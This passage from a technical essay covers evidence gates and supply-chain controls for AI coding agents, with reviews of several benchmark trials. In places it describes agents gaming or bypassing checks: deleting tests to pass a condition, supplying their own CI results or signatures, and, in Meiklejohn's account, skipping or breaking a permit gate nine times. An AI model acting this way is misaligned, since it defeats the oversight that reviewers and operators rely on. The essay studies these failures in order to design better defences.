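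Queues also have limited capacity. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* describes a game developer, Yegge, whose forty or so agents produce about 175 commits a day and sometimes 250. His build takes half an hour, so running one at a time allows 48 builds a day, and on a busy day each would have to cover at least five commits. Yegge stopped testing before the merge. He now merges 120 to 150 commits into the main line at once and has agents fix whatever breaks.

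Danjou, who acknowledges that he sells merge queues, accepts the arithmetic but objects that by the time a test fails, nobody knows which agent was trying to do what. His objection is sound, and large batches have another weakness. If 2% of changes break something, a batch of five passes about 90% of the time and a batch of 150 about 5% of the time. With batches of 150, the main line would be broken almost continuously, and a gate would have no passing record for any version on it. Parallel builds and small batches are better for a company that handles customers' passwords.

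### From source code to a signed image

After the merge, the CI server builds an image from the merged result, and the gate needs a record that connects the two. in-toto, an open framework for records about software production, defines a common format for such records. An in-toto statement has a subject, identified by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about it. A separate field names the type of claim so that a program can interpret it. A simplified statement about the shop's image might look like this.

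```
subject:        shop-image, digest 9f2c...
predicate type: build provenance
predicate:
  builder:      the shop's CI server
  source:       merged result, commit 71ab...
  parameters:   release build
  dependencies: base image and libraries, with their digests
```

The server signs the statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. Such a signed statement is called an attestation. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the risk from a stolen key by issuing a certificate valid for a few minutes and entering signatures in a public log.

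SLSA, whose top source level requires two-party review, specifies what such statements should contain. Version 1.2 has separate tracks for source code and builds. A source record describes how a commit reached a branch, including who contributed and which controls the code host enforced. A build record lists the builder, the inputs and the resulting artifact, as in the example. The source record supports the merged result, the build record connects that result to the image digest, and a reading from production connects the digest to the running program.

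Koch would accept a signed build record as proof of where an image came from, but not as proof that the program meets its requirements or that anyone with authority agreed to its release. SLSA also doesn't require a complete list of dependencies.

The chain is easiest to maintain if the shop builds the image once and deploys the image with that same digest to staging and then production, supplying passwords and addresses from outside the image. Deployment instructions should also name the digest rather than a tag such as "latest". Anyone allowed to publish images can move a tag to another image, so the image deployed might not be the one that was checked.

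The last check happens when the image is about to start. Many companies run their images on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over a group of servers. Kubernetes can send every request to a policy program for checking before accepting it. Koch mentions two such programs, Gatekeeper and Kyverno. For the login limit, the program would look up the statements for the requested digest and verify their signatures. It would then confirm that the CI server built the image from a commit on the main line, and that a current approval allows this digest in production. If any check fails, the program refuses the request. Policy programs can also run in a mode that only warns or logs, which is useful for trying out a new rule but doesn't block requests. A team should also know what its servers do when the policy program doesn't respond, and the safe setting for production is to refuse the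 request.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In February and March 2024, a maintainer known as Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years earning the trust of others on the project, published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Their release archives contained a build script with lines that weren't in the public repository. During builds on certain Linux systems, those lines extracted hidden code from two compressed test files and inserted it into the XZ library. The hidden code allowed the holder of a secret key to run commands on affected systems through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the code in late March after noticing that logins on his test machine had become slow.

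Someone who had read every line of program code in the repository would have missed the instructions that triggered the attack. The repository did contain the test files, but they looked like ordinary damaged data. Release archives of such projects routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so one more difference attracted no attention. Even a genuine approval of the source commit would not have covered the archive that Linux distributions downloaded.

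A build record from an independent server would have helped by tying the archive to a commit, since the malicious lines weren't in any commit. Jia Tan could then have put them in the repository instead, where others could have inspected them, though not necessarily understood them. A signature alone would not have helped, because he signed the archives himself.

The shop runs the same risk on a smaller scale if its build downloads an installation script from another website. Nobody who approves the merged tree has seen that script, and it can change between builds. The build should therefore accept a download only if its digest matches one listed in the repository.

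### What shows that a version is released

An accepted deployment request doesn't show that a version is released, as Pang and colleagues learned at MewDesign. The new image may still be downloading or may have crashed on startup. The shop's list for the login limit has four observations, and each can fail after the previous one succeeds.

| Observation | What it establishes | A fault that it leaves open |
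|---|---|---|
| Running digest on all three server processes | The approved image is in place everywhere | The program can't reach its database |
| Health check | The program answers requests | Some customers get errors when they log in |
| Error logs over a set period | Few requests failed during that period | The limit never takes effect, which causes no errors |
| Six wrong passwords on a test account | The server refuses the sixth guess through the web page | The mobile login has no limit |

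The user-visible check comes closest to what the owner wanted, but it can't replace the digest reading because an older image might pass by chance, for example if someone had blocked the test account. If the new limit wrongly locks out customers, the program logs refusals rather than errors, so the shop should compare the number of refusals with the number it expected.

Sometimes the deployment request times out and the shop doesn't know whether the deployment happened. Whenever MewDesign's workers restart, they read the current state of the repository, the CI system and the servers, and look for any effects of an earlier attempt before deciding whether to act. Here, the worker would read the running digest before sending a second deployment request. If the approved image is already running, it completes the records without sending another request.

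### Gradual rollout and rollback

Many teams first send a small part of their traffic to a new image. In the shop, one of the three server processes could run it for a while. Each expansion of the rollout is a separate transition. The gate should require evidence from the processes already running the new image, and the approval should state how far the rollout may go. The version isn't released until all three processes run the image, even though some customers are already using it.

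The evidence from a small share accumulates slowly. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of logins, the chance that $n$ logins pass without showing it is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the shop needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

logins on the new image. Suppose 300 customers log in every hour and 100 of them reach the new process. A fault that affects one login in a thousand would take about 30 hours to show up with that probability. A trial of one hour reliably reveals only faults that affect at least 3% of logins. "No errors in the first hour" is therefore weak evidence, and the record should include the number of logins along with the duration.

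A slow rollout can be riskier than a fast one, because an attacker can make unlimited guesses on the two processes still running the old image. The shop might reasonably move all three processes to the new image within minutes and roll back quickly if customers complain. The test with six wrong passwords has to send them all directly to the new process. If the shop's servers distribute the attempts evenly across the three processes, the new one receives only two and correctly refuses neither.

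Rollbacks are urgent, so it's sensible to approve them in advance. The approval for releasing the login limit could also permit the on-call engineer to restore the previous image, identified by its digest, within the next 24 hours. After the rollback, the shop can't rely on that image's old staging record, so it reads the digest on all three processes again, tries an ordinary login, and records that the limit is no longer in effect.

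Because of rollbacks, the last gate has to check approvals as well as origin. The image built from M1 has a genuine signature and a correct build record, and neither expires. A policy that accepts every image from the shop's CI server would let an attacker, or a faulty scheduling program, bring back the version without a login limit. If the gate also requires a current approval for the digest, only the image someone has named as the fallback can be restored.

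### Weak points that remain

A single atomic step is possible only where one system holds both the approval and what it protects. The shop's approvals may be in its own database while the main line is on GitHub, and no transaction covers both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact action that the approval service issues and the other service uses up as it acts. An unused reservation works until it expires, even if the owner withdraws her approval, so with a ten-second window a withdrawal can take ten seconds to take effect, plus a small allowance for clocks that disagree. A much shorter window makes legitimate actions fail. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, in which sixteen workers shared a client program, almost no actions finished within a tenth of a second.

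MewDesign's leases keep two workers from handling the same item only if every worker complies with them. Suppose one release worker freezes for ten minutes, its lease runs out and another worker takes over. When the first worker resumes, it may continue a deployment it no longer owns. A numbered lease helps if the servers record the highest number they have seen and reject requests with a lower one. The servers have to make this check because the first worker hasn't detected that its lease ran out.

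Someone who controls the signing key, or the CI server that uses it, can produce perfect records for a malicious image. In 2020, for example, attackers inserted code during a build at SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and the company signed and distributed the result. One defence is to build the same source on a second, independent server and compare the digests, which requires reproducible builds. The key also has to be out of reach of the build steps, as SLSA's highest build level requires. The agent can edit the build script, so if the key is in the same environment, a commit could include an instruction to sign any image.

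According to GitHub's documentation, pushing a branch and merging a pull request both require permission to write repository contents. Once an agent has that permission to push its branch, only the rules on the main line prevent it from merging its own work, and GitHub's newer merge function lets accounts with the right permission bypass those rules. If the agent could also write CI results or approval records, every check in this chain would pass on evidence it had supplied. The shop should give the agent's account permission to push its own branch and nothing that lets it bypass rules, report test results, sign statements or deploy. A separate program, whose code and settings the agent can't change, should hold the credentials for those actions.

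## What trials of evidence gates have found

Restricting an agent's credentials stops it from bypassing a gate, but the gate can still approve bad versions or reject good ones. Researchers have started to measure these errors, and five metrics help to compare their results.

The false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty versions that a gate lets through, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct versions that it stops. Liveness is the share of correct versions that reach the last state. It is often lower than the share that any single gate accepts, because a change has to pass several gates and can also stall without being rejected if a message is lost. Correctness is a property of the code, and researchers usually judge it with tests that the agent never saw. Overhead includes computing, waiting and people's time.

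Suppose the shop's agents propose 100 changes, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty.

| Gate | Correct versions accepted | Faulty versions accepted | False acceptance | False rejection | Faulty share of what it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful gate | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| A gate that accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| A gate that refuses everything | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 100% | it accepts nothing |

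If six of the 76 correct versions later get stuck on the way to production, liveness is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The gate that refuses everything has no false acceptances but also releases nothing, so zero false acceptances means little without the number of correct versions that got through. The last column depends on the agent as well as the gate. If only five of the 100 changes were faulty, the careful gate's figure would fall to about 0.6%, although its error rates hadn't changed.

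### Checkers that accept too much

*TeamBench* (2026) tests agents that work together in separate roles, including language models that act as verifiers. In 1,083 runs with a recorded verdict, the verifiers accepted 49.4% of the incomplete work (95% interval 45.9 to 52.9) and rejected 6.6% of the valid work. The false-acceptance rate ranged from 36% to 77%, depending on which company's model did the checking. Another 942 runs produced no verdict, because of time-outs, faults in the test program or verifiers that hadn't taken their turn. Counting those runs as refusals lowers the false-acceptance rate, but only because it treats the work as refused whether or not it was valid.

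Hand-written checks can be lenient too. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the checks in its own catalogue of agent tasks by deliberately damaging finished work and counting how often a check still accepted it. In 57 task loops from the catalogue, it found 47 checks that would pass if the thing they checked was missing. All of these had shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of real ones, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports. The shop's gate would have the same defect if it required "no failing login tests", because an agent could meet that condition by deleting the tests.

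After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged versions, so the false-acceptance rate was at most about 1.8%, with 95% confidence. When Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the checks and damaged the work in new ways, the rate was 23.3%. The earlier zero mostly reflected how well the repairs covered the kinds of damage that had prompted them. At the 23.3% rate, an agent that submits three different faulty versions would get at least one accepted about 55% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

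### Review as advice and review as a gate

Huang and colleagues ran the largest trial of gates on lifecycle transitions. Their method, Proof-or-Stop, lets a change advance only on fresh evidence about the current source code. They ran 9,240 trials on 24 programming tasks to compare several ways of controlling the same kind of agent, and counted deliverables that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The main comparisons use 1,800 runs per arm, each with a problem injected by the researchers.

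| Arm | How the loop works | Wrong deliverables | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive loop | The agent keeps working within a fixed computing budget | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Advisory review | A reviewer takes part, but the review doesn't control the transition | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
| Gated loop | The change can't advance until the review meets the gate's rule | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

The gated loop produced wrong deliverables 1.6 percentage points less often than the naive loop (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5), or one fewer for every 62 runs. The comparison with advisory review is more interesting for a team that already has reviewers, because both arms had a reviewer and, according to the project's own page, used nearly the same number of tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gain is associated with enforcing the review, not merely with adding a reviewer. Their preregistered primary test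 was the comparison with the naive loop, so the result for enforcement deserves a little more caution.

The trial used 24 tasks, with an average of 75 injected runs per task in each arm, and runs on the same task tend to fail together. The reported interval is somewhat wider than the range of about 1.0 to 2.2 that would result from treating every run as independent, but no calculation can show how the method would perform on other kinds of tasks. All the agents also came from one family of models.

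The headline results don't include how many correct changes each arm finished. That number matters as much as the fall in wrong deliverables from 31 to 2, because a gate can reduce wrong deliverables by blocking correct changes along with wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also attacked their own mechanism by altering signed bundles of evidence in 18 ways, and the checker rejected all 18. In ten test scenarios for an unattended loop, the program never wrongly declared the work done. These are sensible tests of whether the software does what its designers intended, but they can't give an error rate for ordinary use. Even if the ten scenarios had been a random sample, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

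Huang and colleagues also used the method on their own project, where it recorded 1,007 review findings over 565 pieces of work. Of those findings, 94.8% have since been resolved. They report that in a subset they studied more closely, independent review produced 93% of the findings while the author's own tests were passing. This fits the evidence that passing tests establish less than people assume. However, the study has no comparison group, and the project's page lists the code and full data as still in preparation for release.

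### No gated run reached the end

Zhao and colleagues tested the design in which a single gateway writes the official state, and measured how much work was correct as well as how much was blocked. They took 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues, and gave each of three arrangements 30 minutes per task. When the time was up, a separate program froze the agent's patch and ran the hidden tests on it once.

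| Arrangement | Patches that passed the hidden tests | Runs that reached the final state |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 (70%) | not applicable |
| A coding agent and a reviewer, who may send the work back once | 11 of 19 (58%) | not applicable |
| The full gate system, with controller, worker, reviewer and gateway | 7 of 19 (37%) | 0 of 19 |

One run in each of the last two rows has no valid score because the agent had been exposed to an earlier solution or to private material.

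The gate system finalised none of the 12 faulty patches and none of the seven correct ones, so at that last transition its results were the same as those of a gate that refuses everything. Zhao and colleagues don't claim a false-acceptance rate because their data don't include a count of invalid requests to advance the state.

They sorted the 19 failures into four groups after the fact.

| Where the run failed | Runs | An example |
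|---|---|---|
| Artifact and report | 8 | The report identified the diff with a digest that didn't match the one the software had computed |
| Initialisation and identity | 6 | The request to register a task contained an invalid identifier |
| Transport and recovery | 3 | The controller sent the task, but no unambiguous acknowledgement arrived before the allowance for repairs ran out |
| Start-up and policy | 2 | A worker broke the start-up protocol |

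In several runs of the largest group, the patch existed and the only errors were in how the language model filled in its requests. It had to copy opaque identifiers from one request to another, pick the right one of several digests, and write file paths in a fixed format. Small error rates compound over a series of requests. If a run needs ten requests and the model fills in each one correctly 90% of the time, only about 35% of runs finish without a mistake.

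Zhao and colleagues want to keep the checks strict and let ordinary software fill in whatever it can work out. In the shop, the agent would report that it had finished the login limit. A program would then capture the diff, compute its digest, look up the current state version and write the request. The agent would still decide how to repair the counter and how to answer the reviewer. This change would probably help most with the first two groups, but nobody has tested the revised design yet.

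The gates may also have reduced the number of correct patches, because the agents spent part of their 30 minutes filling in requests. Of the 18 tasks with valid scores for both arrangements, the reviewer arrangement solved four that the gate system missed, and the reverse never happened. That difference could be due to chance (exact test, p = 0.125). The plain agent solved six tasks that the gate system missed, and again the reverse never happened (p = 0.031).

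The way the study was run weakens the comparison further. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs on 60 tasks, but the author responsible stopped early after seeing interim results, citing time, resources and the fit between the tasks and the question. They call the study exploratory because, although the 20 remaining tasks had been picked beforehand without regard to outcomes, the decision to stop there had not been made that way. They left out 14 finished runs, in which the reviewer arrangement had solved two of six and the gate system three of eight. The platform's memory was also on throughout, so a later run on a task may have drawn on an earlier one.

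Even so, the closure result was poor. None of the 19 attempts was completed, so the true completion rate under those conditions is unlikely to be above 15%.

### When another revision does harm

The trials by Huang and Zhao and their colleagues put gates between lifecycle states. A version can also go wrong earlier, while the agent is still testing and revising it. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments at this stage. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30 short Python repair tasks and made it revise each program three times, even if the program was already correct.

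When the model received an up-to-date test trace (a report of which inputs failed and how), 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. The share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%, so the model was still finding new solutions, but over the later revisions it broke more programs than it fixed. When the model received only "pass" or "fail" instead of a trace, the share of correct programs stayed at 70.0% and then rose to 72.0%, so repeated revision doesn't always make programs worse.

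The condition for damage follows from three quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that the current program is correct, $\alpha$ the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. A program is correct after the revision if it was correct and survived, or was wrong and got repaired:

$$q' = q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha.$$

Subtracting $q$ gives the expected change:

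$$q' - q = (1-q)\alpha - q\beta.$$

This is negative when

$$q > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The percentages for the second revision correspond to 150 programs, 123 correct beforehand and 27 wrong. The model repaired 4 of the 27 ($\alpha$ = 0.148) and broke 26 of the 123 ($\beta$ = 0.211). The threshold, $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$, is 0.148 / 0.359, or about 0.41. Because 82% of the programs were already correct, which is above the threshold, a further revision was bound to lower the average. The expected change of −0.147 equals the fall from 0.820 to 0.673.

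The programs that are still wrong after one attempt are the hard ones, so $\alpha$ falls as $q$ rises. An agent that tidies up commit B after the commit has passed CI and the staging probe is in the unfavourable region unless its edits almost never break anything.

### Stale test traces and correct programs

Comparing fresh with stale evidence in an ordinary run is misleading because the evidence affects which programs become correct, so the later damage occurs in different sets of programs. Gao and colleagues avoided this by freezing one incorrect and one correct program for each of 27 tasks and starting every condition from those same two programs. They repeated each condition five times, for 135 attempts per condition, and allowed the model to return the code unchanged. The stale trace was a real failure report on the task's incorrect program, presented to the model as if it described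 the correct one.

| What the model received with a correct program | Programs broken by the 7-billion model | Programs broken by the 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Stale trace | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| No test result | 0 of 135 | 10 of 135 |

For the larger model, stale traces raised the damage from 3.0% to 25.2%. This difference of 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0) remained significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. For the smaller model, the difference was not significant.

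Neutral text, a long and irrelevant message, was enough to make the larger model break 17 correct programs, so staleness may explain only about half of the 34 it broke with stale text. The 12.6-point difference between stale and neutral text was not statistically significant after the correction.

In one case, a stale trace led the smaller model to undo a correct repair. A program that encodes text by shifting letters had shifted each letter by 12 places until a repair changed the shift to the correct 4. The trace listed real inputs with their correct outputs, but wrongly presented the old code's failures as the current code's. In all five attempts, the model changed the 4 back to 12. The same thing could happen at the shop if a program sent the agent the failed probe result for commit A after the agent had written commit B. The agent might then rebuild a counter that already worked.

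With current traces, the larger model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones, so another revision should increase the number of correct programs if the share already correct is below about 97%. Nobody tested stale traces on wrong programs. If the model had still repaired 120 of them, that threshold would fall to 120 / 154, or 78%, with stale traces. A team with 90% of its programs correct would then expect a revision to raise that share by about 6 points with current evidence and lower it by about 14 points with stale evidence.

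Both models are small and date from 2024, and the tasks are single functions that may have been in their training data. Current agents probably break correct code less often. They may also respond more readily to whatever evidence they receive, and the larger model was more vulnerable here.

### Guarding the repair loop

Gao and colleagues applied different stopping rules to the 900 recorded sequences of revisions from their first experiment to see what each rule would have accepted. The final column counts the sequences that ended with code that was both accepted and correct, so a gate can't raise this count by refusing everything.

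| Rule for accepting a program | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares it finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| That, and it passes the visible tests | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| That declaration, and it passes a set of extra tests | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% |
| A larger model accepts it, it passes the extra tests, and the evidence behind the revision was current | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

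Tests improved both safety and output, because a rejected change gave the model another chance to revise, whereas the work would have ended if the model's own claim to be finished had been accepted. With only 30 tasks, the observed error rates of zero are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

The experiment's design probably caused most of the large apparent downside of requiring fresh evidence in the last row. Half of the 900 sequences ran under conditions that supplied stale evidence or none, and the rule could hardly accept those. A real gate would rerun the test to get fresh evidence.

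Gao and colleagues also ran a live comparison of 540 attempts on the 27 tasks, because replaying old records can't show how a model behaves when a gate rejects its work. Half the attempts used an ordinary loop that accepted every readable patch. The other half used a guarded loop that tied evidence to the current code, accepted a patch only after extra tests, and kept the last version known to be good.

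| Outcome | Ordinary loop | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that the loop broke | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs that the loop repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Wrong programs accepted as finished | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Correct programs accepted as finished | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The researchers decided beforehand that the guarded loop had to accept demonstrably fewer wrong programs and fall no more than five percentage points behind on correct ones. It met neither condition. One wrong acceptance versus none is too small a difference to show an improvement, and although correct completions fell by 3 points, the interval extends to −8.5, past the five-point limit. The drop from 13 broken programs to none is also less certain than it seems, because all 13 came from three tasks (p = 0.25).

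Across both starting groups, the guarded loop ended with correct code in 228 attempts, compared with 222 for the ordinary loop. The guarded loop marked only 211 of those 228 as finished, so on these counts the guard protected the code well but was too slow to accept it.

### Real repositories

The same group then tested similar guards on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects, using four models. Each model made 144 attempts without the guards and 144 with them.

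| Model | Accepted with guards off | Accepted with guards on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 5, of which 4 wrong | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 3, all correct | 9, of which 6 wrong |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0 | 6, all correct |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0 | 4, all correct |

The loops accepted 27 results in 1,152 attempts, too few to show any effect clearly. Most attempts with the three models for which Gao and colleagues report the number ran out of permitted actions. The six wrong acceptances with the guards on came from two bugs whose gate tests passed incorrect patches, so the evidence was fresh but inadequate.

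Two further experiments with Devstral, of 576 attempts each, varied the separate guards and the number of revisions. Neither found a significant effect. The largest difference was a 6-point gain in correct completions from a final recheck, but it came from four bugs. It was also partly a result of the design, because turning off the recheck removed one of the ways a run could finish.

### A gate during an outage

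A gate in a real product has to keep working after a benchmark would have ended, including when things go wrong. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes one he built for Zabriskie, an app where friends follow live concerts. Each pull request needed a permit file that declared its scope and risk and pointed to a file of evidence. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, partly because one check ran only on machines where someone had chosen to install it.

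The repairs then caused a deadlock that blocked every push. One program modified the evidence file by regenerating it before each push, and another refused any push from a folder with modified files.

After the gate was working, it passed a change that added an animation and left nearly every page blank. The change had a valid permit and had passed its tests, but the tests covered only the loading screen, and the crash happened after that screen. The failure appeared during a live show. Undoing the change the normal way required passing the same gate and would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed the gate and rolled back three deployments at the hosting service.

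This is one developer's account of his own app, and he had approved the weak repairs. It still describes a kind of false rejection that none of the benchmarks included, in which a gate delays the removal of a fault it had let through. Advance approval for a rollback to a named image would have avoided that delay.

### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues report a clear benefit from gates, while Zhao and colleagues report a severe loss, partly because they counted different things. Huang and colleagues mainly counted wrong deliverables, and the system that finalised nothing would have scored perfectly on that measure.

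The amount of work left to the language model probably explains more of the difference in results. Zhao and colleagues counted every routing message, report and recovery step against the same 30-minute limit as the programming, and they required the model to assemble strictly formatted requests itself. Their result is strong evidence against building a gate that way, but only weak evidence against gates in general. Proof-or-Stop could plausibly lose its advantage too if its agents had to fill in as many identifiers, but neither trial varied that number.

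The frozen-program experiments by Gao and colleagues test how stale evidence affects the model that reads it, without a gate. A gate before the merge might stop a program damaged this way, but the agent would still have wasted a revision and might waste another. It is therefore worth checking which version a trace belongs to inside the repair loop as well as at its end. Their live comparison and repository trials do test guards and show no benefit, but they used weaker models and mostly small tasks, which limits how far that result applies to current agents.

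In all these controlled trials, programs and models supplied the evidence. None of the trials measured what happens in production when a person's approval expires because the code has changed, and Pang and colleagues recorded only one such expiry at MewDesign.

A company could collect the missing data by recording, for each approval that lapses, how long the second review took and whether it found a serious fault. At the costs assumed earlier for the login limit, the rule breaks even if one second review in 2,500 finds a serious fault. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the company would need about 7,500 consecutive second reviews that find none, which only a very large company could collect in a reasonable time.
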